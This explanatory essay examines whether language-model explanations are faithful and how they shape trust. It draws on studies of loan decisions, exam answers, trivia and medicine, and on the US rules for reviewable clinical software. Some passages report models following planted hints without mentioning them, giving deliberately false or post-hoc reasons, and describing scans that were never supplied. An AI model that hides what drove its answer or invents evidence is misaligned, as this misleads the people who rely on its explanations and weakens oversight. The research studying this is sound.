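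An explanation can raise the score without giving any reason for the answer. Suppose the model writes only "this case is nowhere near the borderline." A predictor would rightly expect the same answer to a slightly different file, and NSG would go up. Something like this seems to happen in the NSG study, where predictors without an explanation tended to expect changes that did not occur. When the model's answer had stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from reassurance that the model will keep its answer, but how much cannot be determined from the score alone.

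An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict the model's choices. In one of the car dilemmas, GPT-5.2 wrote that both outcomes were identical and that it had chosen the first arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. If that was true, the explanation was completely faithful, but it gives no basis for prediction. Mayne and colleagues list this as a case their method cannot judge, because checking it would require running the model repeatedly to see whether its choices split between the two outcomes.

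The applicant with two grounds for refusal is an intermediate case. "The repayments are too high" is a true cause, but a predictor who relies on it will wrongly expect an approval once the repayments come down, because the defaults are still grounds for refusal. A prediction test counts this against the explanation, much as the removal test does, but here the result is reasonable because the applicant would make the same mistake and apply again for a smaller loan that the model would also refuse.

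So an explanation's predictive value is good evidence that it is faithful to what the model would do in other cases, but weak evidence that it is faithful to what happened inside the model in this one. A loan applicant needs the first kind of faithfulness, and a loan officer mostly does too, while a developer looking for the faulty component needs the second. NSG is also an average over thousands of cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether the explanation in her own letter is faithful. If GPT-5.2 wrote the letter, and if loan files behaved like the cases in the study, there would be roughly a one in thirteen chance that the explanation would lead every predictor to the wrong answer about a similar case.

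## Persuasiveness, and what explanations do to trust

The readers in the one-in-thirteen result were language models, and they only had to guess another model's next answer. A loan officer who reads an explanation has to decide whether to let the refusal stand. Researchers have run several experiments on how explanations affect decisions like hers, mostly with members of the public. The results depend a good deal on whether the experiment measured what people said about the model or what they did with its answers.

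### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a model when researchers ask them, for example by rating the sentence "I trust this assistant" from 1 to 5. Agreement is how often their final answer matches the model's. Unlike appropriate reliance, neither measure takes into account whether the model was right.

Stated trust can change while behaviour stays the same. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers questioned a language model about scientific papers and then edited text it had written. One version of the software gave ordinary source citations. The other split the model's answer into separate claims, matched them with evidence in the papers and flagged the claims that had none. Participants reported significantly less trust in the model with the second version, but they did not edit its text significantly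 more. Checking was hard work and they had limited time. The study measured reliance by how much of the text they changed, which shows agreement but not whether they should have changed more.

Agreement can also rise without any gain in appropriate reliance. Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 of the model's decisions, 50 right and 50 wrong. The table gives invented results for files with only the decision, files with an explanation that makes every decision look better, and files with an explanation that helps her tell right decisions from wrong ones.

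| What she sees | Right decisions she accepts (of 50) | Wrong decisions she accepts (of 50) | Times she agrees with the model | Decisions she judges correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision only | 30 | 25 | 55 | 55 |
| Persuasive explanation | 38 | 33 | 71 | 55 |
| Informative explanation | 38 | 17 | 55 | 71 |

With the persuasive explanation, she agrees with the model on 71 decisions instead of 55, but she still judges only 55 correctly, because she accepts eight more right decisions and eight more wrong ones. With the informative explanation, she agrees with the model no more often than before but judges 71 decisions correctly. A researcher who measured only agreement would wrongly prefer the persuasive explanation.

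The harm persuasion does depends on how often the model errs. If 90 of the 100 decisions are right and the loan officer accepts right and wrong ones at the same rates as in the table, the persuasive explanation raises her correct judgements from 59 to about 72. She is no better at spotting errors and accepts slightly more of them, but she does better overall because the model she is agreeing with is usually right. Experiments generally use a model that is wrong half the time, which makes the errors easy to study but makes persuasion look worse than it would with a more accurate model.

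AI explanations were persuasive before chatbots too. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right.

### Five versions of the same exam answer

People who can check an answer themselves don't need its explanation, and including them in an experiment can hide the explanation's effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) therefore looked for people who could follow an explanation but probably not solve the problem. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. One problem asks for the value of a definite integral and offers four options.

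Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full trace is visible to users. R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Four of the problems were the same for everybody, and the other four came at random from a larger set. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a flat $3. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people at random to each of five conditions:

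- Answer only: R1's answer and nothing else.
- Reasoning trace: the answer with R1's full trace.
- Reasoning summary: the answer with a summary of the trace in under 250 words, by a different model, GPT-4o-mini.
- One-sided explanation: the answer with an argument that it is correct, by DeepSeek V3, which received the answer and an instruction to explain why it is right.
- For and against: the answer with reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, also by DeepSeek V3.

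The table shows how often people accepted R1's answers, how many of their judgements were correct, and a measure that Palod and colleagues call false trust.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
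| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the for-and-against condition improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided explanation comes closest to their description, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. The trace does not fit it. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw it judged as many answers correctly as people who saw both sides. Palod and colleagues also write that only the for-and-against condition beat the answer alone on both right and wrong answers, but the summary did too. People who saw the summary accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong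 ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for people who saw only the answer.

The figures for false trust fit the conclusion even less well. Palod and colleagues define it as

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted)

They write in their introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their table, false trust is highest with no explanation, at 47.3%. They attribute this high baseline in a footnote to the participants' limited knowledge, which may be right but applies to all five conditions.

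Part of the trouble is the measure, because false trust falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. False trust is useful for judging how likely an accepted answer is to be right, but a bank worried about missed errors needs to know what share of wrong answers people accept.

Chance could account for most of these differences. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference between two conditions has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided explanation changed acceptance of wrong answers by four points. Both the one-sided explanation and the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about as much as the margin of error.

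Palod and colleagues also compared each condition with the for-and-against condition, using regressions that allow for differences between participants and between problems. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017), and the odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone (p = 0.032). They made four comparisons for each outcome, so neither result meets the threshold of p < 0.0125 set by the Bonferroni correction, a strict standard adjustment for multiple tests. They report no regression that compares the trace or the one-sided explanation directly with the answer alone, although their headline finding depends on that comparison.

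Judging by this study's data, a one-sided argument probably leads people to accept more wrong answers than an argument on both sides does, but it is unclear whether people accept more wrong answers with a one-sided argument than with no explanation at all.

A less prominent result is more relevant to plausibility and faithfulness. After each problem, everyone who had seen an explanation answered the question "Did the AI reasoning help you understand how the model reached its answer?" The share who said yes was 83% for the one-sided explanation, 72% for the two-sided one, 64% for the summary and 57% for the trace. The two-sided explanation differed significantly from each of the others. People most often said yes to the one-sided explanation, which another model had written after seeing only the question and the answer, and least often to the trace, which R1 wrote while working out its answer.

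R1's traces are long and repetitive, which may have contributed to this along with a preference for tidy arguments. Some people may also have taken the question to mean "did this help you understand the solution?" But a bank's applicant would read the letter in much the same way.

When people called a trace helpful, they also accepted the answer more often (87% of the time, against 36% when they called it unhelpful) but judged fewer answers correctly (56% against 67%). The cause could run in either direction, since someone who already believes an answer may be more inclined to find its reasoning clear.

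Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation, with 80% of their judgements correct, though the groups are small. Those who thought they could solve it with more time did best with arguments on both sides (64%, against 47% with the answer alone). Those who could not solve it did about equally well with the trace, the summary and arguments on both sides (57% to 59%, against 47% with the answer alone). If this holds up, explanations help least when people can already judge the case, as a loan officer who knows the bank's rule can.

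### Arguments for and against

Showing people both sides has a drawback, which an earlier experiment had already found. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to check factual claims that other people had written to be hard to judge. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons. Each person checked 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help, and 16 people received each kind. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

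| Help | Correct judgements when ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right | Correct judgements when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments that the claim is true and that it is false | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than people who had no help. This is the clearest case of harm from an explanation in these experiments, but the estimate is rough because each condition had only 16 people. Showing arguments on both sides removed the harm, but accuracy fell by 14 points on the claims that ChatGPT had got right. Since ChatGPT was right on most claims, overall accuracy works out at roughly 69% with both sides, against 74% with the one-sided explanation. People who read the passages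 were right 73% of the time, but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

When a model can write a convincing case for either side of a claim, readers have no easy way to choose between them, as the transcripts show. Asked to argue that a true claim about Neptune was false, ChatGPT wrote that the planet has 14 known moons, "contradicting the claim that it has more than 13." Many readers will notice that 14 is more than 13. But when it argued for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins, it simply stated that he ranks third, when he was fifth, and misled some of the participants.

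The two studies also used the method differently. Si and colleagues hid ChatGPT's verdict and showed only the arguments, so people could not defer to it. Palod and colleagues showed R1's answer first and then the reasons for and against it. In both studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw both sides than when they saw one, but they also accepted fewer right answers.

Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how accurate the model is and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and people accept its right and wrong answers at the rates that Palod and colleagues measured. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 would be wrong. People who see arguments on both sides would accept 47 of those errors, compared with 54 for people who see the trace, but they would also reject 66 more right answers. That might be worthwhile in a hospital but would not be at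 a help desk. The calculation leaves out that people would probably come to trust a model more if it is usually right.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from a larger and better controlled test of whether explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers. In the study, 308 people in the United States saw replies from an invented chatbot called Theta. The questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, came from children's books of odd facts. In a pilot, fewer than half of the people had got any given question right. Each participant saw eight replies, one for each combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources.

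| What Theta's reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people guess wrong, so the wrong answer often sounds more likely.

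Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Averaged over replies with and without sources, acceptance rose from 70% to 79% for right answers and from 73% to 80% for wrong ones. These increases are close to the persuasive row in the invented loan table, though acceptance of right answers rose slightly more. People also became more confident in their final answer and much less likely to ask a follow-up question (after a right answer, 28% did so with an explanation and 71% without one). They could not tell justifications of right answers from justifications of wrong ones, rating how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

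Sources alone, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Those who did click got more questions right, and the difference was largest when Theta was wrong (37% correct, against 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them). People who choose to click may differ in other ways, so the sources may not account for all of this difference. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% back to 77%, undoing most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make people less inclined to look at the sources, though the drop in clicking was small and only marginally significant.

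The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or invented sources could make things worse by making a wrong answer seem more credible.

They also found that three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of South America's 430 million, which is about half, in support of the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations and 73% of those with no explanation. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which all come from just three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

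In the study by Si and colleagues, contradictions were the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation. But these contradictions were a feature of models from 2023 and 2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their wrong answers will be harder to spot, even if their explanations are no more faithful.

### Length and the sound of certainty

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people for the probability that a model's answer was correct, because a yes or no judgment doesn't show how sure they are. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o had given to exam or trivia questions. The model had chosen its answer first and explained it in response to a second prompt, so these were true post-hoc self-explanations, unlike the one-sided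 explanations in the study by Palod and colleagues.

Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence with the model's own, which they took from the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. They used a measure called AUC:

AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read their ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities carried information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

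People were also too confident on average. Steyvers and colleagues grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If people give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, the gap is 30 points. The gaps were much larger for people than for the models, and on the multiple-choice questions people mostly erred by believing the model too readily. Steyvers described this to UC Irvine (2025) as a disconnect between what models know and what people think the models know.

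The choice of questions may exaggerate people's overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would overestimate its accuracy on these questions for that reason alone. This does not affect the finding that participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that depends only on how they ranked the answers.

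In a second experiment, they instructed the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give long reasons, brief reasons or none. Each question appeared with every level of stated certainty, whatever the model's real confidence. The models followed these instructions. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

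"I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations raised it further, but people who read them were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the statement of certainty (AUC 0.54 against 0.57). This looks like the same persuasive pattern, except that the length of the explanation raised confidence, rather than its presence.

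When Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy better, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that accurately reports how sure the model was can therefore help readers judge its answers, but it did not help them answer the questions themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. Readers who learn that an answer is doubtful also need a better one to turn to. Unlike a loan officer, who can apply the bank's rule, the people answering these trivia questions had nothing else to go on.

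### Does it matter to readers whether an explanation is faithful?

Experiments support fairly well the claim that explanations raise trust even when they are unfaithful, that is, when they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. The experiments have hardly tested the claim that faithfulness makes no difference to how much trust an explanation produces. People often say that explanations raise trust whether or not they are faithful, which could mean either claim.

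Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence on unfaithful explanations, although they did not set out to study them. To write Theta's explanations, they chose an answer to each question, right or wrong, and asked ChatGPT why it was correct. No model had reached those answers by the reasoning in the explanations, so none of the explanations could be an accurate account of how a model reached its answer, but they still raised agreement.

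Kim and colleagues also ran a preliminary study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine treated its replies as a more or less faithful account of how it had arrived at its answers, especially if a reply went step by step or cited sources. Three others, who all knew language models well, firmly rejected this idea.

To find out whether faithfulness itself matters, researchers have to vary it and hold other things steady. Most of the experiments vary something else.

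| Study | What the researchers varied | Could the explanation report how the answer came about? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether there was an explanation or sources, and whether the answer was right | No, because the researchers supplied the answer |
| Palod and colleagues | The kind of explanation, and whether the answer was right | Perhaps for the trace and its summary, not for the others |
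| Si and colleagues | Passages, one-sided or two-sided arguments | Perhaps for the one-sided explanation |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated certainty | Perhaps, but the researchers dictated the certainty |
| Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?* | The placing and style of the reasons, including deliberately false ones | Sharma and colleagues assumed so, except for the false ones |

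Steyvers and colleagues did vary one part of faithfulness, which was whether a model's statement "I am sure" matched its actual confidence. Readers responded to the words in both cases and had no way to know which statements of certainty were true.

Sharma and colleagues asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help, and showed them a language model's suggestions in 11 styles. Some gave no reasons, some gave reasons before or after the headline, and in two styles the researchers had told the model to give a deliberately false explanation. Participants rated each response on its own from 1 to 5 for good sense, usefulness and trust, then ranked groups of responses side by side by trustworthiness.

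When people rated the responses separately, style made no significant difference on any measure. Most somewhat or strongly agreed that they trusted the assistant, even when it was lying about its reasons. When they ranked the responses, they put the false explanations below the ordinary ones, but above a response in which the assistant said it had thought carefully and gave no reasons. Sharma and colleagues infer that people can spot misleading explanations when they can compare them, but are poor at it when they see only one response at a time, as users normally do.

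This evidence is weaker than it seems. The separate ratings also showed no difference between responses with and without reasons, so the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect effects of this size. Headlines have no right answer, so the experiment could not test whether people accepted more errors. The comparison also assumes, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, that the ordinary explanations were faithful. Given the results of the hint and removal tests, some probably weren't.

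The rankings also may not show that people detect unfaithfulness. A model that has to invent false reasons may produce ones that fit the headline badly, and people would then rank them lower for being implausible. A false explanation that fitted well, such as "income too low" for a refused loan, might have ranked as high as a true one.

Faithfulness can affect a reader's trust only by changing the text of an explanation. Often it changes the text very little, so there is no reason to expect readers to respond differently. The text changes a great deal when the real cause is embarrassing. A letter that said "we refused your loan because of your postcode" would immediately and deservedly lose the applicant's trust. So in the cases that matter most, faithful explanations seem likely to produce less trust than unfaithful ones.

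The hint test could be used to check this. Researchers could collect cases in which a model switched to a wrong answer because of a planted hint, such as the remark about the Stanford professor. One group of readers would see the wrong answer with an explanation that credits the hint, a second would see it with an explanation of similar length and fluency that omits the hint, and a third would see only the answer. The difference between the first two groups in how often they accept the wrong answer would show how much the omission misleads readers. The researchers would also need cases in which the hint pointed to the right answer, to tell whether readers were judging the answer or rejecting any answer whose explanation mentioned a hint.

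## Reviewable advice in medicine

Most people in the trust experiments could judge an explanation only by how it read. A doctor who gets advice from a language model can also examine the patient, look at the test results and draw on her training. Reviewability is how well a clinician can check the grounds for a piece of advice against the patient and medical knowledge. It differs from faithfulness, and may matter more to a doctor deciding about one patient. In the United States, Congress made it a condition for exempting some medical software from regulation.

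### Checking the grounds

An exam question from *Faithful or Just Plausible?* shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large vacuoles with microbes inside. The right answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder.

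Suppose a model gives this diagnosis and cites the hair and the blood cells. A paediatrician can examine the boy's hair and blood smear and confirm in a textbook that the syndrome produces both signs. If all of this holds up, she has good reason to accept the diagnosis, even if the model recalled the question from its training data or followed a line in the prompt saying that the answer was A. In either of those cases the explanation would be unfaithful, but its grounds would still be sound and checkable. An explanation can also be faithful but impossible to check at the bedside, for example if a model truthfully states that the case resembled others in its training data.

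As with the bank's loans, a sound reason in one case does not guarantee a right answer in the next, so she will have to check again for every child.

She can also check only what the explanation contains. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes work by Ismail and colleagues, who wrote five difficult clinical scenarios with weighted marking criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. A doctor could check every line of such an answer, find it all true, and not notice that it never mentions an emergency referral. Misstated certainty is easier to catch than an omission if she goes back to the record. Jiang and colleagues also cite a test on 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than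 half the time, often by turning a "possible" finding into a definite one.

### The exemption in American law

In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of that category. The software must meet four conditions, which are roughly these:

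1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional to review independently the basis of its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

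The fourth condition requires that recommendations be reviewable. "The basis" for a recommendation could mean its clinical grounds or whatever produced it. The distinction hardly matters for a program like MYCIN, because its rules are both. It matters a great deal for a language model, because the model's self-explanation cannot be assumed to show what produced the recommendation. If "the basis" means the clinical grounds, a checkable justification is enough, even if the model composed it afterwards. This reading seems closer to the purpose of the condition, which is to keep the decision with the professional.

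The FDA issued its guidance on the exemption in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The agency asks makers to explain in plain language whom the software is for, what data it needs and how they developed and validated it. It also asks that the software alert the professional to missing or unexpected patient data. Most of this is documentation that a company writes once, and a model's explanation of a particular answer could not replace it. In 2022, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options rather than one answer. In the revision, it said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

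The exemption is narrow. A model that reads scans fails the first condition, however good its explanations are. The third condition covers only advice to professionals, unlike the EU's right to an explanation, which belongs to the person affected by a decision. The fourth also depends on the testable assumption that professionals who can review the basis of advice will do so and will catch the errors.

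### Which of the cited reasons change the answer

Two studies have used the removal test on medical exam questions to find out whether models depend on the clinical facts they cite. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* used 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each question, a model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a short passage quoted from the question. The researchers blacked out one passage at a time and asked the question again. Removing the passage changed the model's answer for only about 10% of the steps.

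The paper acknowledges that this figure is a lower bound on how much the cited facts mattered, because removing one fact at a time misses the influence of redundant facts. In the case of the silver-haired boy, the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned his several hospital stays for bacterial infections.

The paper also reports that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and presents this as a sign of unfaithfulness. The comparison is misleading because ChatGPT-5 started with 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. Removing a step spoiled about 5% of the right answers and corrected about 31% of the wrong ones, so the model lost four or five right answers for every two or three it gained, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. The high correction rate comes from eight questions on which the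 model was probably unsure to begin with.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models, each answering 150 questions. For each answer, the model named five clinical concepts behind it, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts. This share was lowest for symptoms, at 19.2%, and highest for anatomical findings, at 31.8%.

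Another result in the same paper puts this number in doubt, though Bolla and colleagues do not compare the two. To measure the models' robustness, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing its clinical content, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The table compares the two results.

| Model | Answer changed after a rewording | Answer changed after removal of a cited concept |
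| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, deleting a fact that the model had called decisive changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. Some of the 23.3% is therefore probably noise, and the true share of necessary concepts may be lower. The comparison is rough because rewording changes the whole text, while deletion changes only part of it. Some rewordings also lost clinical detail. In the paper's worked example, rewording turns a newborn's cleft palate into "distinct facial features", and the model changes its diagnosis.

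Bolla and colleagues emphasize what they call the correctness paradox. Cited concepts were necessary to the answer 21.2% of the time when it was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. They suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language. A simpler explanation is redundancy, since a well-supported answer survives the loss of any one clinical sign, whereas an answer the model barely favors will change after almost any edit. Their other results fit this equally well. Necessity was lower on easy questions and for models that gave the same answer run after run. The test seems to measure how strongly a model favors an answer at least as much as whether its explanation is faithful.

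Their finding about agreement between models is more useful to a doctor. Two models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, also with an overlap of 9%. Some of the gap may come from different names for the same clinical finding. Even so, a doctor who gets the same diagnosis from a second model should compare the two models' reasons before she treats the agreement as confirmation.

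### Hints from the doctor, and scans that nobody attached

The hint test gave clearer results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Claude followed the hint on 80% of questions, ChatGPT on 74% and Gemini on 85%. Their accuracy fell from around 90% without the hint to 20%, 26% and 13% respectively. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of its explanations, and followed it about as often when it mentioned the hint (80.4%) as when it did not (79.6%).

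The hint was blunt, and nothing in the prompt warned that it might be false, so a model could reasonably have taken it as information from the user. The explanations were only two to four sentences long, and the researchers searched them for set phrases, which would miss a subtle mention of the hint. But doctors routinely put such hints into prompts. A referral letter names a suspected disease, or a doctor types in her own first guess and asks what the model thinks. If the model agrees and cites only the blood results, she will take its answer for an independent second opinion when it may only be repeating her guess. She could not detect this by reviewing the model's stated reasons, but she could avoid it by leaving her guess out of the prompt.

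The same researchers tested whether the position of the right answer influenced the models. They gave each model three worked examples in which the right option was always B, followed by a question whose right answer was not B. The models chose B on only 1% or 2% of these questions, and their accuracy rose slightly. No explanation mentioned position, which was accurate here because position had no influence. Turpin and colleagues had found a strong effect of this kind in 2023, so either the newer models resist it or these exam questions are too easy for it to show.

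An explanation can also cite evidence that does not exist. Asadi and colleagues (2026) found that models that accept images often describe a scan that nobody attached, including findings and reasoning, and that they can score well on medical image questions without seeing any images. A made-up finding is unfaithful, but anyone who has the scan open and can read it can easily check the finding. A general practitioner who has only the model's text cannot tell a made-up finding from a real one.

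### Radiologists with explanations and without

The strongest evidence that explanations help doctors comes from a randomised experiment with radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, working from a few lines about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no help. The others saw advice from GPT-4, including its errors, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation that ended in a diagnosis.

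| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own diagnoses correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Correct on matched cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | | | 77.6% |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 89.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 94.0% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without help. It also beat the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning lets radiologists judge when to follow the model and when to override it.

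But GPT-4 also got more cases right when it wrote step by step, with 16 of the 20 correct against 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed right diagnoses about nine times in ten, so the extra right diagnosis could by itself raise a group's average by as much as 4.5 points or so. That would leave less than three of the 7.2 points attributable to the explanation, well within the margin of error.

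Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. In a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the odds of a right answer compared with the diagnosis-only group. They then kept only the matched cases, where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases the advantage disappeared, and the group with five diagnoses came out slightly ahead. The percentages fit a set of eight cases, nearly all of which GPT-4 must have got right. Such a set can show that the format makes little difference when the advice is good, but it has too few wrong answers to test whether an explanation helps a radiologist notice bad advice, which is the main reason for wanting one.

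Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 come closer to an answer.

| Advice | GPT-4 right, explanation sound | GPT-4 right, explanation faulty | GPT-4 wrong, explanation sound | GPT-4 wrong, explanation faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |

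Radiologists who read a step-by-step explanation followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. Those who saw a single diagnosis, sometimes with a brief rationale, followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the rationale was sound. So the step-by-step explanation did not help them reject errors, at least compared with the plainer answer. Spitzer and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on the contrast with the five-diagnosis format, which did much worse.

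Faults in the explanation made little difference either. With step-by-step advice, radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the explanation was faulty. In the other two formats, they agreed less often when it was faulty, by 9 and 13 points. But the faulty and sound explanations came from different cases, and harder cases may have caused both the faults and the disagreement. Perhaps the radiologists saw the correct diagnosis in the images and gave little attention to the text, which would be good practice but would mean that the explanation contributed nothing.

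The result for the five-diagnosis list is evidence against the idea that showing alternatives keeps people alert. In the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time. In three of those cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. The list also gave reasons for each diagnosis but none against it, unlike the two-sided arguments that lowered acceptance of wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' study.

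These findings are based on 20 explanations per format and a GPT-4 version from early 2024. Spitzer and colleagues note that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice.

### When the advice is wrong

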